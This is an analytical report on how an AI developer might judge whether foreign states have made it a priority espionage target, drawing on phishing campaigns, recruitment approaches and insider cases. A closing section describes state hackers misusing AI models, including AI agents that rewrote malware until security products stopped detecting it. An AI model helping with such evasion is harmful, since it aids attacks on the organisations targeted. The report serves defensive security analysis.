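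Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI's head of security judged that a campaign like this would occur in 60% of years if the company were a priority target and in 40% if it were a routine one. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a starting probability of 20% to 27%. That is well below the 38% in the earlier example, where the messages went only to the few engineers who ran the storage for the model weights.

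### What a company can't see in personal accounts

OpenAI's statement that its controls worked is more reassuring about corporate email than personal email. OpenAI said the attempts on its employees' accounts failed, and it described a check that found the messages had not reached corporate addresses. It did not describe a similar check of the personal accounts its source had mentioned.

Any company has trouble detecting attacks on its employees' personal email accounts. It filters and logs its corporate email, but an outside provider does this for personal accounts. The company usually has no right to inspect those accounts and may not know their addresses. It learns of an attack if the employee or an outsider notices and reports it. Proofpoint thanked a threat research team at Yahoo for its help with the SweetSpecter investigation. Yahoo runs a large consumer email service, so it can see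 attacks on personal accounts that an employer can't. OpenAI did not say who had sent the tip.

A personal account can be valuable to an attacker even if it contains no company files. It may reveal who an engineer's friends are, whether he has money troubles and which of his other accounts use it for recovery. The attacker can also use it to write to his colleagues, who have good reason to trust the address.

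The blind spot distorts the comparison between routine and priority operations, because a more patient attacker has more reason to avoid the company's filters. Suppose a routine team sends 16 messages to corporate addresses and 4 to personal ones, while a priority team sends 4 to corporate addresses and 16 to personal ones. If the company's filter catches everything sent to corporate addresses and employees report a quarter of the rest, the company counts 17 messages from the routine team and 8 from the priority team. If the state replaced the routine team with the priority team, the company would record about half as much phishing, even though both teams sent 20 messages.

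A developer can detect more phishing by asking employees to report suspicious messages in their personal accounts and promising not to read anything else. It should count these reports separately from those for work accounts, because a rise in attempts on personal accounts is informative even when the total is falling. However, a new reporting rule could also increase the number of reports.

### TA419: the developer as bait

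In the recent case that is hardest to interpret, hackers used a developer's name in messages to people outside the company. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (30 September 2026) attributes the messages to TA419, a group that Proofpoint considers aligned with China. According to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*, TA419 has been trying since at least April 2025 to steal passwords from people at American and Japanese think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms.

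In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026). At the time, people in Washington were arguing about the American military's use of Claude, Anthropic's model.

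From 8 July the group impersonated Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and later Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. It invited AI policy experts to join a nonexistent advisory committee or contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls and supply chains.

These first messages contained no malicious links. Only people who replied received one, which led to an imitation of Microsoft's file-sharing service with a false login window. The page sent whatever the victim typed to Microsoft's real servers, so the login succeeded even if the account required a one-time code. The hackers wanted to capture the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in, and use it to enter the account. ITPro reports that Proofpoint recommends defending against this with passkeys, a form of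 login that works only on the genuine website.

This approach is harder to detect than SweetSpecter's, so a developer might detect fewer such messages sent to its own staff. A filter can recognise a malicious attachment, but a polite invitation contains little for it to flag, and a person who ignores the invitation never sees the link.

Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* puts the number of people targeted in the campaign at fewer than ten, spread across a handful of organisations. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler thought the message from "Parker" seemed slightly off, checked with others in his field and realised it came from an impostor. Parker said Engler was one of two people who had received suspicious messages in her name in early July. According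 to РБК-Україна's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic*, a Ukrainian news report, researchers have found no confirmation of a successful break-in, though the full campaign may have been larger.

The February message could mean that Anthropic itself had become a priority target. An analyst who advises on the military use of Claude may have unpublished correspondence with the company. If hackers took over his account, they could write to Anthropic's staff from a genuine address that the staff already trusted. The campaign would then have been an early step towards the developer.

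The evidence fits an interest in policy better than an interest in stealing technology. The group sent the experts questions about regulation and military use, and none of the questions in the published accounts were about how Anthropic trains or stores its models. In July it switched to a former official and an economist, neither of whom worked for a developer. Help Net Security also reports that the group has registered web domains imitating those of Japan's defence minister, the Heritage Foundation and an association that handles Japan's relations with Taiwan. Anthropic was thus one of several names that the group used because its targets would recognise them. Proofpoint told Reuters that the choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone", which leaves room for theft as a second aim.

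With invented figures again, if a campaign like this would occur in 12% of years when the developer was a priority target and in 10% of years when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2. That would raise a 20% probability that the developer is a priority target to 23%. Most of that small rise would apply to other American AI developers too, because a state that wants to know about AI export controls and military use is interested in the whole industry.

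The attribution to China doesn't justify raising the figure further. Reuters reports that Proofpoint based the attribution partly on the group's malware and infrastructure, and partly on how its targets matched Chinese intelligence priorities. An analyst who then cited the campaign as proof that China prioritizes AI policy would be counting the choice of targets twice.

A phishing message sent in a developer's name would be much stronger evidence if the hackers went on to target the company itself. For example, they might use a stolen think-tank account to ask an Anthropic engineer about the company's servers. Anthropic would notice the connection only if it knew about the earlier message, which was sent to someone else. To learn about such messages, a developer can give its outside contacts an easy way to check whether a message is genuine and record each check.

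### TA415 and the questions of the moment

A year before TA419 wrote to AI policy experts, another Chinese group used a similar method to gather information about trade. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* describes a campaign in July and August 2025 by TA415, which American indictments identify as a private contractor in Chengdu. Proofpoint attributed the campaign to TA415 with high confidence because it shared infrastructure and methods with the group's earlier operations.

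TA415 posed as John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and asked for comments on a draft sanctions law. It also impersonated the US-China Business Council and invited people to a private briefing. According to SecureWorld's *China-Linked APT41 Targets U.S. Trade Policy Stakeholders in Cyber Espionage* (2025), the July messages coincided with trade talks in Sweden, where the two governments extended a tariff truce. The recipients included law firms, government agencies, business associations and at least one foreign government.

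In September 2024 the same group was attacking aerospace, chemicals, insurance and manufacturing companies, but less than a year later it was asking about sanctions. Proofpoint thinks such changes suggest that whoever directs the group has given it new tasks, though the exact reasons are often unclear.

The subject of a phishing message is therefore a fair guide to what a state currently wants to know, but it reveals little about how much the state will spend to find out. A contractor can move from aircraft to trade policy, and later to AI, with the same staff and much the same budget. When TA419 began sending messages to AI policy experts, Mark Kelly, the Proofpoint analyst who studied the group, told ITPro that the messages represented "an extension of that remit rather than a departure from it".

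A security team can allow for this by comparing each lure with the news of the same month. If Congress is debating export controls, any interested service would send a message about them. A message about the software a developer uses to move model weights between data centres would be more surprising, since no public debate would explain it.

A single contractor taking up a new subject is consistent with a routine operation. If several groups working for the same state began targeting one developer within a few months and left its competitors alone, that would be stronger evidence that the state had decided to give that developer priority. None of the published cases fits this pattern.

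### Other states

Little is public about phishing of AI developers' staff by states other than China in 2025 and 2026. Operations against other targets show that several of these states have the necessary skills. Paul Hastings' *Chinese Cyber Actors Impersonate House Committee Chair*, a law firm's briefing, describes an Iranian group that poses as journalists or scholars and sometimes invents several people who join the same conversation. It also describes Kimsuky, a North Korean group that poses as reporters to steal passwords from academics and think tanks, then uses the passwords for further espionage. In 2017 and 2018, Russian military intelligence imitated the US Senate's email domains to steal its staff's passwords.

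These groups could use the same methods against an AI company with little preparation. Technology companies may already be more familiar with North Korea's fake recruiters, who approach staff with job offers, than with its fake reporters.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that these states aren't trying. Proofpoint withheld OpenAI's name in 2024, and OpenAI waited about five months to disclose the campaign. A company that received a tip and blocked the messages might never mention them. The published record also depends heavily on the email that Proofpoint happens to see, since it investigated SweetSpecter, TA415 and TA419. A developer that relied only on this record would probably worry too little about countries that don't appear in it.

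### Which features suggest priority

The table ranks features of a phishing campaign from the strongest to the weakest evidence that the developer is a priority target. The ranking is a judgement based on these few cases, and the order of neighbouring rows is debatable.

| Feature | What it suggests | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The message relies on unpublished details of the company's systems, or carries malware built for its internal tools | Priority, and perhaps an earlier break-in or an inside source | Not reported in the SweetSpecter campaign |
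| The recipients control access to the weights and have no public profile | Priority | OpenAI has not published the recipients' jobs |
| The sender returns over many months, by new routes, after the company blocks each attempt | Priority | Not reported in the SweetSpecter campaign |
| The sender has found employees' private addresses | Somewhat more than routine interest | SweetSpecter wrote to personal accounts, but most addresses in its campaigns appeared public |
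| Every recipient works for the same developer | Deliberate interest in that developer | SweetSpecter |
| The subject matches a current policy dispute | Interest in the dispute | TA415 and TA419 |
| The sender convincingly impersonates a real person | Very little, because the method is so common | TA415, TA419 and Glitter Carp |
| The sender uses the developer's name to deceive outsiders | Interest in the outsiders | TA419 |

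Routine attackers would rarely have unpublished details about a developer. A phishing message that includes them calls for the most urgent response, because the information must already have leaked.

The table doesn't include the number of recipients. SweetSpecter and TA419 each had fewer than ten known targets, but SweetSpecter's all had ties to one company, while TA419's were spread over several organisations. SweetSpecter's campaign is therefore better evidence that a particular developer was being targeted.

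Persistence is the easiest of the top three features to check, but only if the security team keeps old records. A team that deletes blocked messages after 30 days will treat an attacker's fourth attempt in a year as a new, minor incident. If it keeps the messages and the names of the intended recipients, it can check whether someone has been trying to reach the same engineer since the spring.

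## Recruitment approaches and false job applicants

A state can also get a developer's secrets by winning over an employee or by getting its own candidate hired. Both methods take longer than phishing and may require someone to keep up a false identity for months, so they should be better evidence of priority than a phishing email. But the company usually learns of an approach only if the employee recognises it and decides to report it, so the number of known approaches depends heavily on how alert and open the staff are.

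### How an approach develops

Intelligence officers begin by looking for someone with useful access and a reason to cooperate. Mark Trott, a former FBI counterintelligence officer in San Francisco who now works for a security company, says that spies search documents and social media until they find a target's weakness. He says some hire private detectives to learn the target's routine, then stage a chance meeting. His account appears in World Journal's *矽谷籠罩間諜陰霾 AI大廠發出警告*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the San Francisco Standard.

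The recruiter then makes contact under a cover story, such as working for a consulting firm that needs an expert. The supposed client first asks for something harmless, such as a research paper or a policy analysis, and later for classified material or a company's proprietary information. Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence and espionage division, described this pattern in a video that the law firm Steptoe summarised. Even if nobody reads the early work, the recruiter learns how the person responds to money, and the person gets used to the arrangement. If the person has hidden the income from an employer, the recruiter can also threaten to reveal it.

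The most detailed recent evidence of this method comes from outside the AI industry. In early June 2026, the FBI, Britain's MI5 and the domestic intelligence agencies of Australia, Canada and New Zealand (the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing countries) issued what they called an unprecedented joint notice. Bloomberg Law's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026) quotes the notice's main claim, that China's military intelligence services use professional networking sites and job platforms to target government and military personnel, as well as "anyone with access to classified or privileged information".

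About a week later, American authorities seized 13 web domains belonging to fake consulting companies. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department, FBI Disable 13 Websites Backed by Suspected Chinese Agents* summarises the affidavit behind the seizures. The affidavit alleges that, from November 2023, the conspirators advertised jobs such as "Senior Analyst" and "International Affairs Consultant" on ordinary hiring platforms, including Upwork and Wellfound. They used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, moved conversations to encrypted apps, and paid relatively large sums for reports. Contracts and confidentiality agreements made the companies look legitimate. The recruiters then pressed people for "exclusive" or "insider" information. The conspirators have denied that any foreign government was involved.

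Both documents are mainly about current and former government and military staff, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy. The same approach could easily be used on a developer's staff, since a fake consultancy could ask about training methods as readily as about military policy, but neither document shows that Chinese services have done this. Some developers also work for governments, and a recruiter might approach one of their employees because he holds a security clearance, in which case the real target would be the government.

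The fake consultancies resembled bulk phishing in that their advertisements were open to anyone who used the platforms, and the applicants selected themselves. If one engineer at an AI developer answered such an advertisement, that would be very weak evidence that the company is a priority target. It would be much stronger evidence if a consultancy wrote only to that developer's engineers and asked questions that only they could answer.

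The early stages of an approach are also hard to tell from ordinary business. Investors pay industry specialists for advice, and recruiters often write to AI engineers. A request for protected information is less common, but a competitor might make one too. An employee who declines the first harmless task therefore ends the contact before it produces useful evidence.

Developers can also miss approaches to former employees. The conspirators in the American case pursued both current and former government employees, and AI researchers change jobs often. Someone who left a developer last month may remember most of what a recruiter wants to know, and has no particular reason to tell their old employer about a consulting offer.

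### Approaches to staff at AI companies

In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal described, in a report republished by Mint, how OpenAI trains its employees to recognise spies. In one scenario, a stranger at a San Francisco playground keeps turning up with a child and asking an OpenAI parent about work. Trainers also warn of people who offer money, eavesdrop in cafes or try to seduce employees. Staff are told not to wear the company's logo outside the office, and to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

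The playground spy comes from a training scenario, and the Journal doesn't report that the meeting happened. OpenAI's trainers may have based the scenario on a real attempt or adapted it from a government handbook. The training would look much the same either way, so it is evidence of what the company fears but only weak evidence that anyone has tried this approach.

In another story from the training, a foreign intelligence service sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room in Russia. When he turned her away, it sent a redhead and then a young man. If the story is true, the service considered him worth several attempts.

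A case at Google is better documented, though the woman's identity and employer are not publicly known. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, an Italian summary of a New York Times investigation, describes how a woman approached an engineer in Google's AI division at a New York gym in 2026. She said she came from a Californian town near where he grew up and shared his love of climbing. He declined her invitation to dinner, then ran into her near his hotel the next day. He reported the coincidences to Google's security team, which later told him she was very probably a spy.

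If the security team was right, someone had researched the engineer's childhood and hobbies and knew where he was staying on a trip, which takes more preparation than sending a LinkedIn message. The woman also tried again after he refused. But people often use gyms near their hotels, so the second meeting is less surprising. The published account doesn't explain how the security team reached its conclusion or identify any state involved. According to the Times investigation, rival companies also spy on the industry, as do China, Russia and Gulf countries.

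### The reported doubling of honey traps

A member of Google's security team told the Times that suspected honey traps had nearly doubled in the past year, and that many of them targeted the AI division. This is one employee's estimate, with no published counts or definition of "suspected".

Greater awareness could have produced most of the rise, as with other counts of reported activity. If training raised the share of approaches that staff recognise from 30% to 40%, and the share of recognised approaches that they report from 40% to 55% (invented figures), reports would rise by 83% without any more approaches. The Journal doesn't say when Google began its warnings, which may have been before the year in question.

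Publicity probably had a similar effect. In October 2025 The Times of London reported on "sex warfare" in Silicon Valley, and other outlets repeated the story. NDTV's *Spy Who Married A Techie* quotes James Mulvenon, who advises American companies on investing in China, as saying he was getting "an enormous number" of sophisticated LinkedIn requests from attractive young Chinese women.

Other figures show a much smaller rise. According to Key4biz, in fiscal year 2025 the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency identified about 2,900 attempts by foreigners to get sensitive information or technology from companies and universities with security clearances, about 7% more than the year before. These organisations are used to reporting suspicious contacts, so a change in reporting habits should distort their figures less. But that fiscal year ended in September 2025, before most of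 the period that the Google estimate covers, and the agency counts every kind of attempt. Its figures make a general surge before autumn 2025 less likely, but they don't show what happened afterwards.

Google could test the estimate by comparing the AI division with the rest of the company. Suppose reports rose from 30 to 56 across the company, from 10 to 24 in the AI division and from 20 to 32 elsewhere. If the whole company had the same training and read the same news, the 60% rise elsewhere is a rough measure of the effect of awareness. The AI division's reports rose by a factor of 2.4, and dividing that by 1.6 leaves a 50% increase to explain. If the AI division's staff also grew by half while the rest of the company stayed the same size, that growth would account for the remaining increase.

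Without those figures, the reported doubling is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio only a little above 1. If a rise like this appeared in 50% of the years when a developer was a priority target and 35% of other years, it would raise a 20% estimate that the developer is a priority target to 26%. The figure could also fall while a foreign service's interest stayed the same. Key4biz reports that some companies have discussed no longer sending single men to international conferences, and companies that did this might record fewer honey traps.

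### Planted, recruited, coerced or self-motivated

A developer that discovers an insider theft needs to know what led to it, because such a theft can result from years of work by an intelligence service or from one employee's ambition.

| Kind of insider | How it starts | What the developer might see | Evidence of priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted applicant | A service sends someone to apply, sometimes under a stolen identity | A work history that former employers can't confirm, or repeated applications to one team under different names | Some, if the applicants keep aiming at the same sensitive team |
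| Recruited employee | An outsider pays or persuades someone already on the staff | Colleagues who say they refused similar offers | Potentially strong, if the recruiter prepared for this company |
| Coerced employee | An outsider threatens someone's family, safety or reputation | Sudden distress, or an unexplained request to change duties | Potentially strong, but the employee has good reason to hide it |
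| Person acting alone or for a rival | The employee wants money, a better job or a company of their own | Large downloads before a resignation, or an undisclosed business | Almost none |

Planted applicants no longer need to move to the target's country. Rozhavsky said that some foreign actors get remote jobs at American companies under the stolen identities of real Americans. Accomplices in the United States provide computers or network connections that hide where the worker is. A false identity doesn't reveal the applicant's motive, since some people lie just to get a well-paid job. Applicants can also easily send the same application to a hundred companies. The head of security would learn more from which job the applicant seeks. Someone who would take any remote programming work is probably not part of a priority operation against her company, but someone who reapplies under a new name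 to the team that stores the model weights might be.

Saudi Arabia allegedly recruited two Twitter employees to get access to users' data. Prosecutors said the Saudi government paid one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, $300,000 and gave him a luxury watch, according to Courthouse News' *Judge May Free Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case*. They accused the other, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up the private data of 6,000 users in 2015. Alzabarah fled to Saudi Arabia, and a jury found Abouammo guilty in 2022. The Saudis wanted to identify critics of the kingdom and had no apparent interest in Twitter's technology. An AI developer also holds its users' private conversations, so a state might recruit one of its engineers to identify critics, without seeking the model weights.

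Coercion is harder to document. In October 2026 American authorities arrested a man they accused of following and intimidating an employee of Palantir, a data analysis company. According to investigators cited by Key4biz, he acted for the Russian government, which wanted to frighten Palantir's staff because the company supports Ukraine. The alleged intimidation did not involve a demand for secrets. A person who gives in to blackmail has as much reason to stay silent as the blackmailer, so the absence of public cases at AI developers is weak evidence that none have happened.

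Employees who take secrets for a competitor are a more familiar problem. Apple and OpenAI have been in litigation over claims that employees took confidential files to new jobs, and Elon Musk's xAI has sued an engineer who went to OpenAI. A security team that logged every such incident as possible espionage would have a long list of signs that indicated little about foreign states.

### Linwei Ding

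In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department described this as the first American conviction for economic espionage related to AI. But on 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Much of what journalists and lawyers had written about the case is therefore out of date.

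Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the prosecution's chronology. He uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. The files covered Google's own AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

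Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* adds that he founded a company in China in 2023 and told potential backers that it could replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. While he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office. Later that year he applied to a Chinese government programme that funds technology specialists.

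If these dates are right, Ding began copying files months before the Chinese company made its offer, and more than a year before he applied to the state's programme. This order is consistent with Ding wanting to start a business and looking for money wherever he could find it. The prosecution's chronology doesn't include an intelligence officer who picked him out, approached him under cover or paid him for documents. Ding applied to the government himself, which is the reverse of a recruitment approach. Undiscovered earlier contacts could change this assessment, but the known facts give a likelihood ratio close to 1.

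Chhabria ruled that no rational jury could conclude beyond a reasonable doubt that, while copying the files, Ding knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. A security team doesn't need proof of that standard, but it does need evidence that a state was devoting effort to Google. Proof of Ding's intentions wouldn't have provided that.

Ding's convictions for the thefts stand, subject to an appeal reported in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and called the theft "systematic" and "brazen". In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions didn't require a jury's verdict and don't revive the espionage charges.

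A damaging theft can therefore happen without any escalation by a state. RAND's SL3 already covers insiders, so a company that discovered a theft like Ding's would have reason to question whether it had reached SL3. Such a theft alone would not justify moving to SL4.

Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents had been available to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this defence, but wide access still matters for judging approaches, because when thousands of people can read a secret, a recruiter can choose the loneliest or most indebted of them. A Reuters investigation that NDTV published in November 2026 found a similar problem at OpenAI, where anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps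 much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. At a company with such open access, an approach to a junior engineer on an unrelated team might be as serious as one to a senior researcher.

The same article still described Ding as having stolen the information "on behalf of China", three months after the ruling. Anyone compiling a list of state operations from news reports needs to check how each case turned out.

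### Abdulrahman Alfozan

Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and former OpenAI engineer, with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, so the case is narrower than many headlines suggest. In the Twitter case, they accused Abouammo of failing to register as an agent of a foreign government, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Twitter Worker Remains Jailed, Despite 3 Judges’ Release Orders* reported at the time.

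Alfozan joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. The Justice Department says that around 28 September 2026 he hid a recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used. The recorder was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port. OpenAI found it two days later, traced it to him and called the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that investigators later recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings.

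Some of the evidence points to Saudi Arabia. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, prosecutors say Alfozan used an internal OpenAI tool to ask about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with HUMAIN, a state-owned AI company. They also found photographs of television panels in other OpenAI rooms. *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, by Metz and Mekelburg, reports that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI project. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his entire bond.

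His first lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the electronics found in his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box. He and his family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. The defence said his wife's immigration status did not allow her to stay in the United States beyond that date. He has been a permanent resident since 2020 and was close to becoming a citizen. His current lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

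Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October because he thought Alfozan might flee. In mid-November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence of spying or trade-secret theft by Alfozan, or of any work for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse released him on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At that hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, though an engineer may have such material for his work.

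The next day the government asked the court to revoke his release, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

The royal's attempt to recruit Alfozan is ambiguous even if the prosecutors have described it accurately. Saudi Arabia is building an AI industry and hires engineers openly, so an offer from a well-connected Saudi could be an ordinary job offer. An engineer who hoped to join such a project might secretly collect information to impress his next employer. He might also look up what OpenAI's executives were discussing with Saudi ministers. A government negotiating with OpenAI would want the same information, but to help it negotiate rather than to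 copy a model. OpenAI said it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data.

The discovery of an insider is weaker evidence that a developer is a state's priority target if nobody knows who directed him. Suppose an insider working for the state would be discovered in 5% of years if the developer were a priority target and in 2% if it weren't, while an insider acting on his own would be discovered in 3% of years either way. If it is unclear which kind has been discovered, the likelihood ratio is (5 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 1.6, which raises a 20% estimate that the developer is a priority target to 29%. Proof that the state had directed him would raise the ratio to 2.5 and the estimate to 38%, while proof that he had acted on his own would return the estimate to 20%.

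### Jacob Coxon's claim of 90% certainty

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI. He later told the podcast host Patrick Bet-David that China already had spies at both companies and, when asked how sure he was, said 90%. He was arguing that a lead over China gives America little protection, because China could steal the companies' advances whenever it liked.

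According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, his reasons are that AI developers vet their staff far less than defence contractors do and have put fast hiring ahead of counterintelligence. He therefore wants compulsory background checks and perhaps restrictions on whom developers can hire. These reasons explain why it would be easy to place a spy, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done it. The published accounts of the interview mention no particular person or incident.

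Paul Triolo, a specialist in China's technology policy and cybersecurity, called the claim irresponsible, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. His objection has some merit, because a former insider's figure of 90% sounds authoritative and would cast suspicion on colleagues of Chinese origin.

Coxon could nevertheless be right. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and each has the same independent chance, p, of working for Chinese intelligence. The chance of at least one spy is 1 − (1 − p)^5,000, which reaches 90% when p is about one in 2,200. That isn't an absurd rate, especially if "spy" includes someone who occasionally answers a friend's questions for money. But the same calculation would apply to any technology company of that size, including many that no state regards as a priority. Having one spy is also far from being able to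 steal the companies' advances at any time, which depends on what the spy can reach and copy.

Security consultants make similar estimates. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal after Alfozan's arrest, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." Holden Triplett, a former FBI official who co-founded a security consultancy, estimates that more than a thousand intelligence officers are in Silicon Valley. Both men have relevant experience, and both sell protection against the threat they describe. Neither estimate helps tell a priority target from a company that receives routine attention.

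### Why nationality is not a sign, and a documented approach may be

Some officials in the Trump administration regard the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness in itself. Antena 3 cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo that put researchers from China at 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States, and Americans at 37%. (The figures cover the whole field, although the broadcaster also presents them as the make-up of the companies' staff.) A leading developer would therefore employ many Chinese researchers whether or not Beijing had any special interest in it, so their presence is not evidence that it has become a priority target (the likelihood ratio is 1).

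Nationality is also a poor way to identify individual spies. If a company had 1,000 employees from one country and one of them worked for that country's intelligence service, suspicion of the whole group would be wrong in 999 cases. It would also miss spies from elsewhere, such as Abouammo, a citizen of the United States and Lebanon whom a jury found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia.

A state may find it easier to put pressure on an employee whose parents live within its reach, which is a reason to offer such employees help and a confidential way to report threats. These family ties affect how exposed the company is, but they don't show that it has become a priority target, because the exposure is the same before and after a state changes its priorities. If the company treats these employees as suspects, they are likely to stop reporting approaches, and it will lose some of its best sources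 of information about them.

A recruitment approach is a deliberate act, aimed at a particular person at a particular time, but its value as evidence depends on what the employee wrote down. A useful record includes the date, the cover story, the exact questions, anything the stranger knew that isn't public, and what happened after the employee said no. A note like "a recruiter seemed odd" is weak evidence six months later, when nobody remembers what he asked.

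Suppose three engineers who run storage for the model weights each report, within four months, that a different consultancy offered to pay for a short paper and eventually asked how the company moves weights between data centres. The head of security should count the three offers as one campaign, since one team probably made them all. If she thinks such a campaign would be discovered in 40% of years when the company was a priority target and in 10% of other years, the likelihood ratio is 4, and her estimate of the probability that the company is a priority target rises from 20% to 50%. Before relying on that figure, she should check whether the engineers had described their work on public profiles, where a team doing routine intelligence collection could have found them.

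## State-linked accounts on the developer's own models

Some hackers who work for foreign governments use an AI developer's models to write code, research victims and draft messages. The developer can examine what they typed, which gives it evidence that most companies lack. A state-linked account is one that the developer attributes, with stated confidence, to people working for a government.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish cases of state-linked accounts using their models. Whether a case suggests that a state is targeting the developer depends on what the user wanted from the model, so a long list of cases is not proof by itself.

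| What the user does | Public example | What it suggests about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model to attack someone else | Russian-speaking hackers who used Claude against Ukrainian officials | It makes a useful product |
| Uses the model to attack or discredit its developer | ChatGPT accounts tied to a smear campaign against OpenAI | Someone sees the company as an opponent |
| Asks the model about the developer's staff, suppliers or systems | No clear example involving a state | Someone may be preparing an operation against the company |
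| Collects the model's answers to train another model | Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude | Someone wants the model's abilities, though perhaps only a competitor |

Most of the state-linked cases are attacks on other people, the only kind of case that has no direct bearing on whether the developer is itself a target.

### Hackers who use the model against other people

The best-known case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a suspected state-sponsored campaign that it made public in November 2025. The operators built a framework that used Claude to run autonomous attacks on other organisations, so the campaign is very weak evidence that a state had made Anthropic itself a priority target.

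Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, GTG-20006, used Claude at every stage of its spying, from building target lists to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

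Google's reports describe similar behaviour by more groups. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia who used Google's Gemini model in late 2025. An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona the target would respond to. A Chinese group posed as a security researcher while planning tests against specific American organisations. In May, Google reported that a North Korean group had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check that exploits for them worked. Google published further editions in September and November. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, the November edition describes Chinese and North Korean hackers who use AI to analyse stolen information and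 impersonate recruiters.

By September, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, was willing to assume that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’*. If he is right, any popular model will have state hackers among its users, whether or not a state is interested in its developer. Finding some is therefore weak evidence that the developer is a priority target, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

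These cases can still help a developer indirectly, because they sometimes reveal whom the hackers planned to attack. GTG-20006 was interested in drones as well as diplomats. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system, and then spent several days working out the product's design, parts and suppliers. An AI developer that found its own name among the hackers' targets would have much better evidence of foreign intelligence interest than their presence on its platform provides.

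### How developers attribute accounts

To link accounts to a state, developers rely mainly on shared infrastructure, the users' behaviour and outside tips. All three played a part in the SweetSpecter case. After an outside source warned OpenAI in May 2024 that SweetSpecter was phishing its staff, OpenAI examined the infrastructure behind the campaign and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure. Based on a credible source's assessment, OpenAI concluded that the accounts "likely belonged" to the group.

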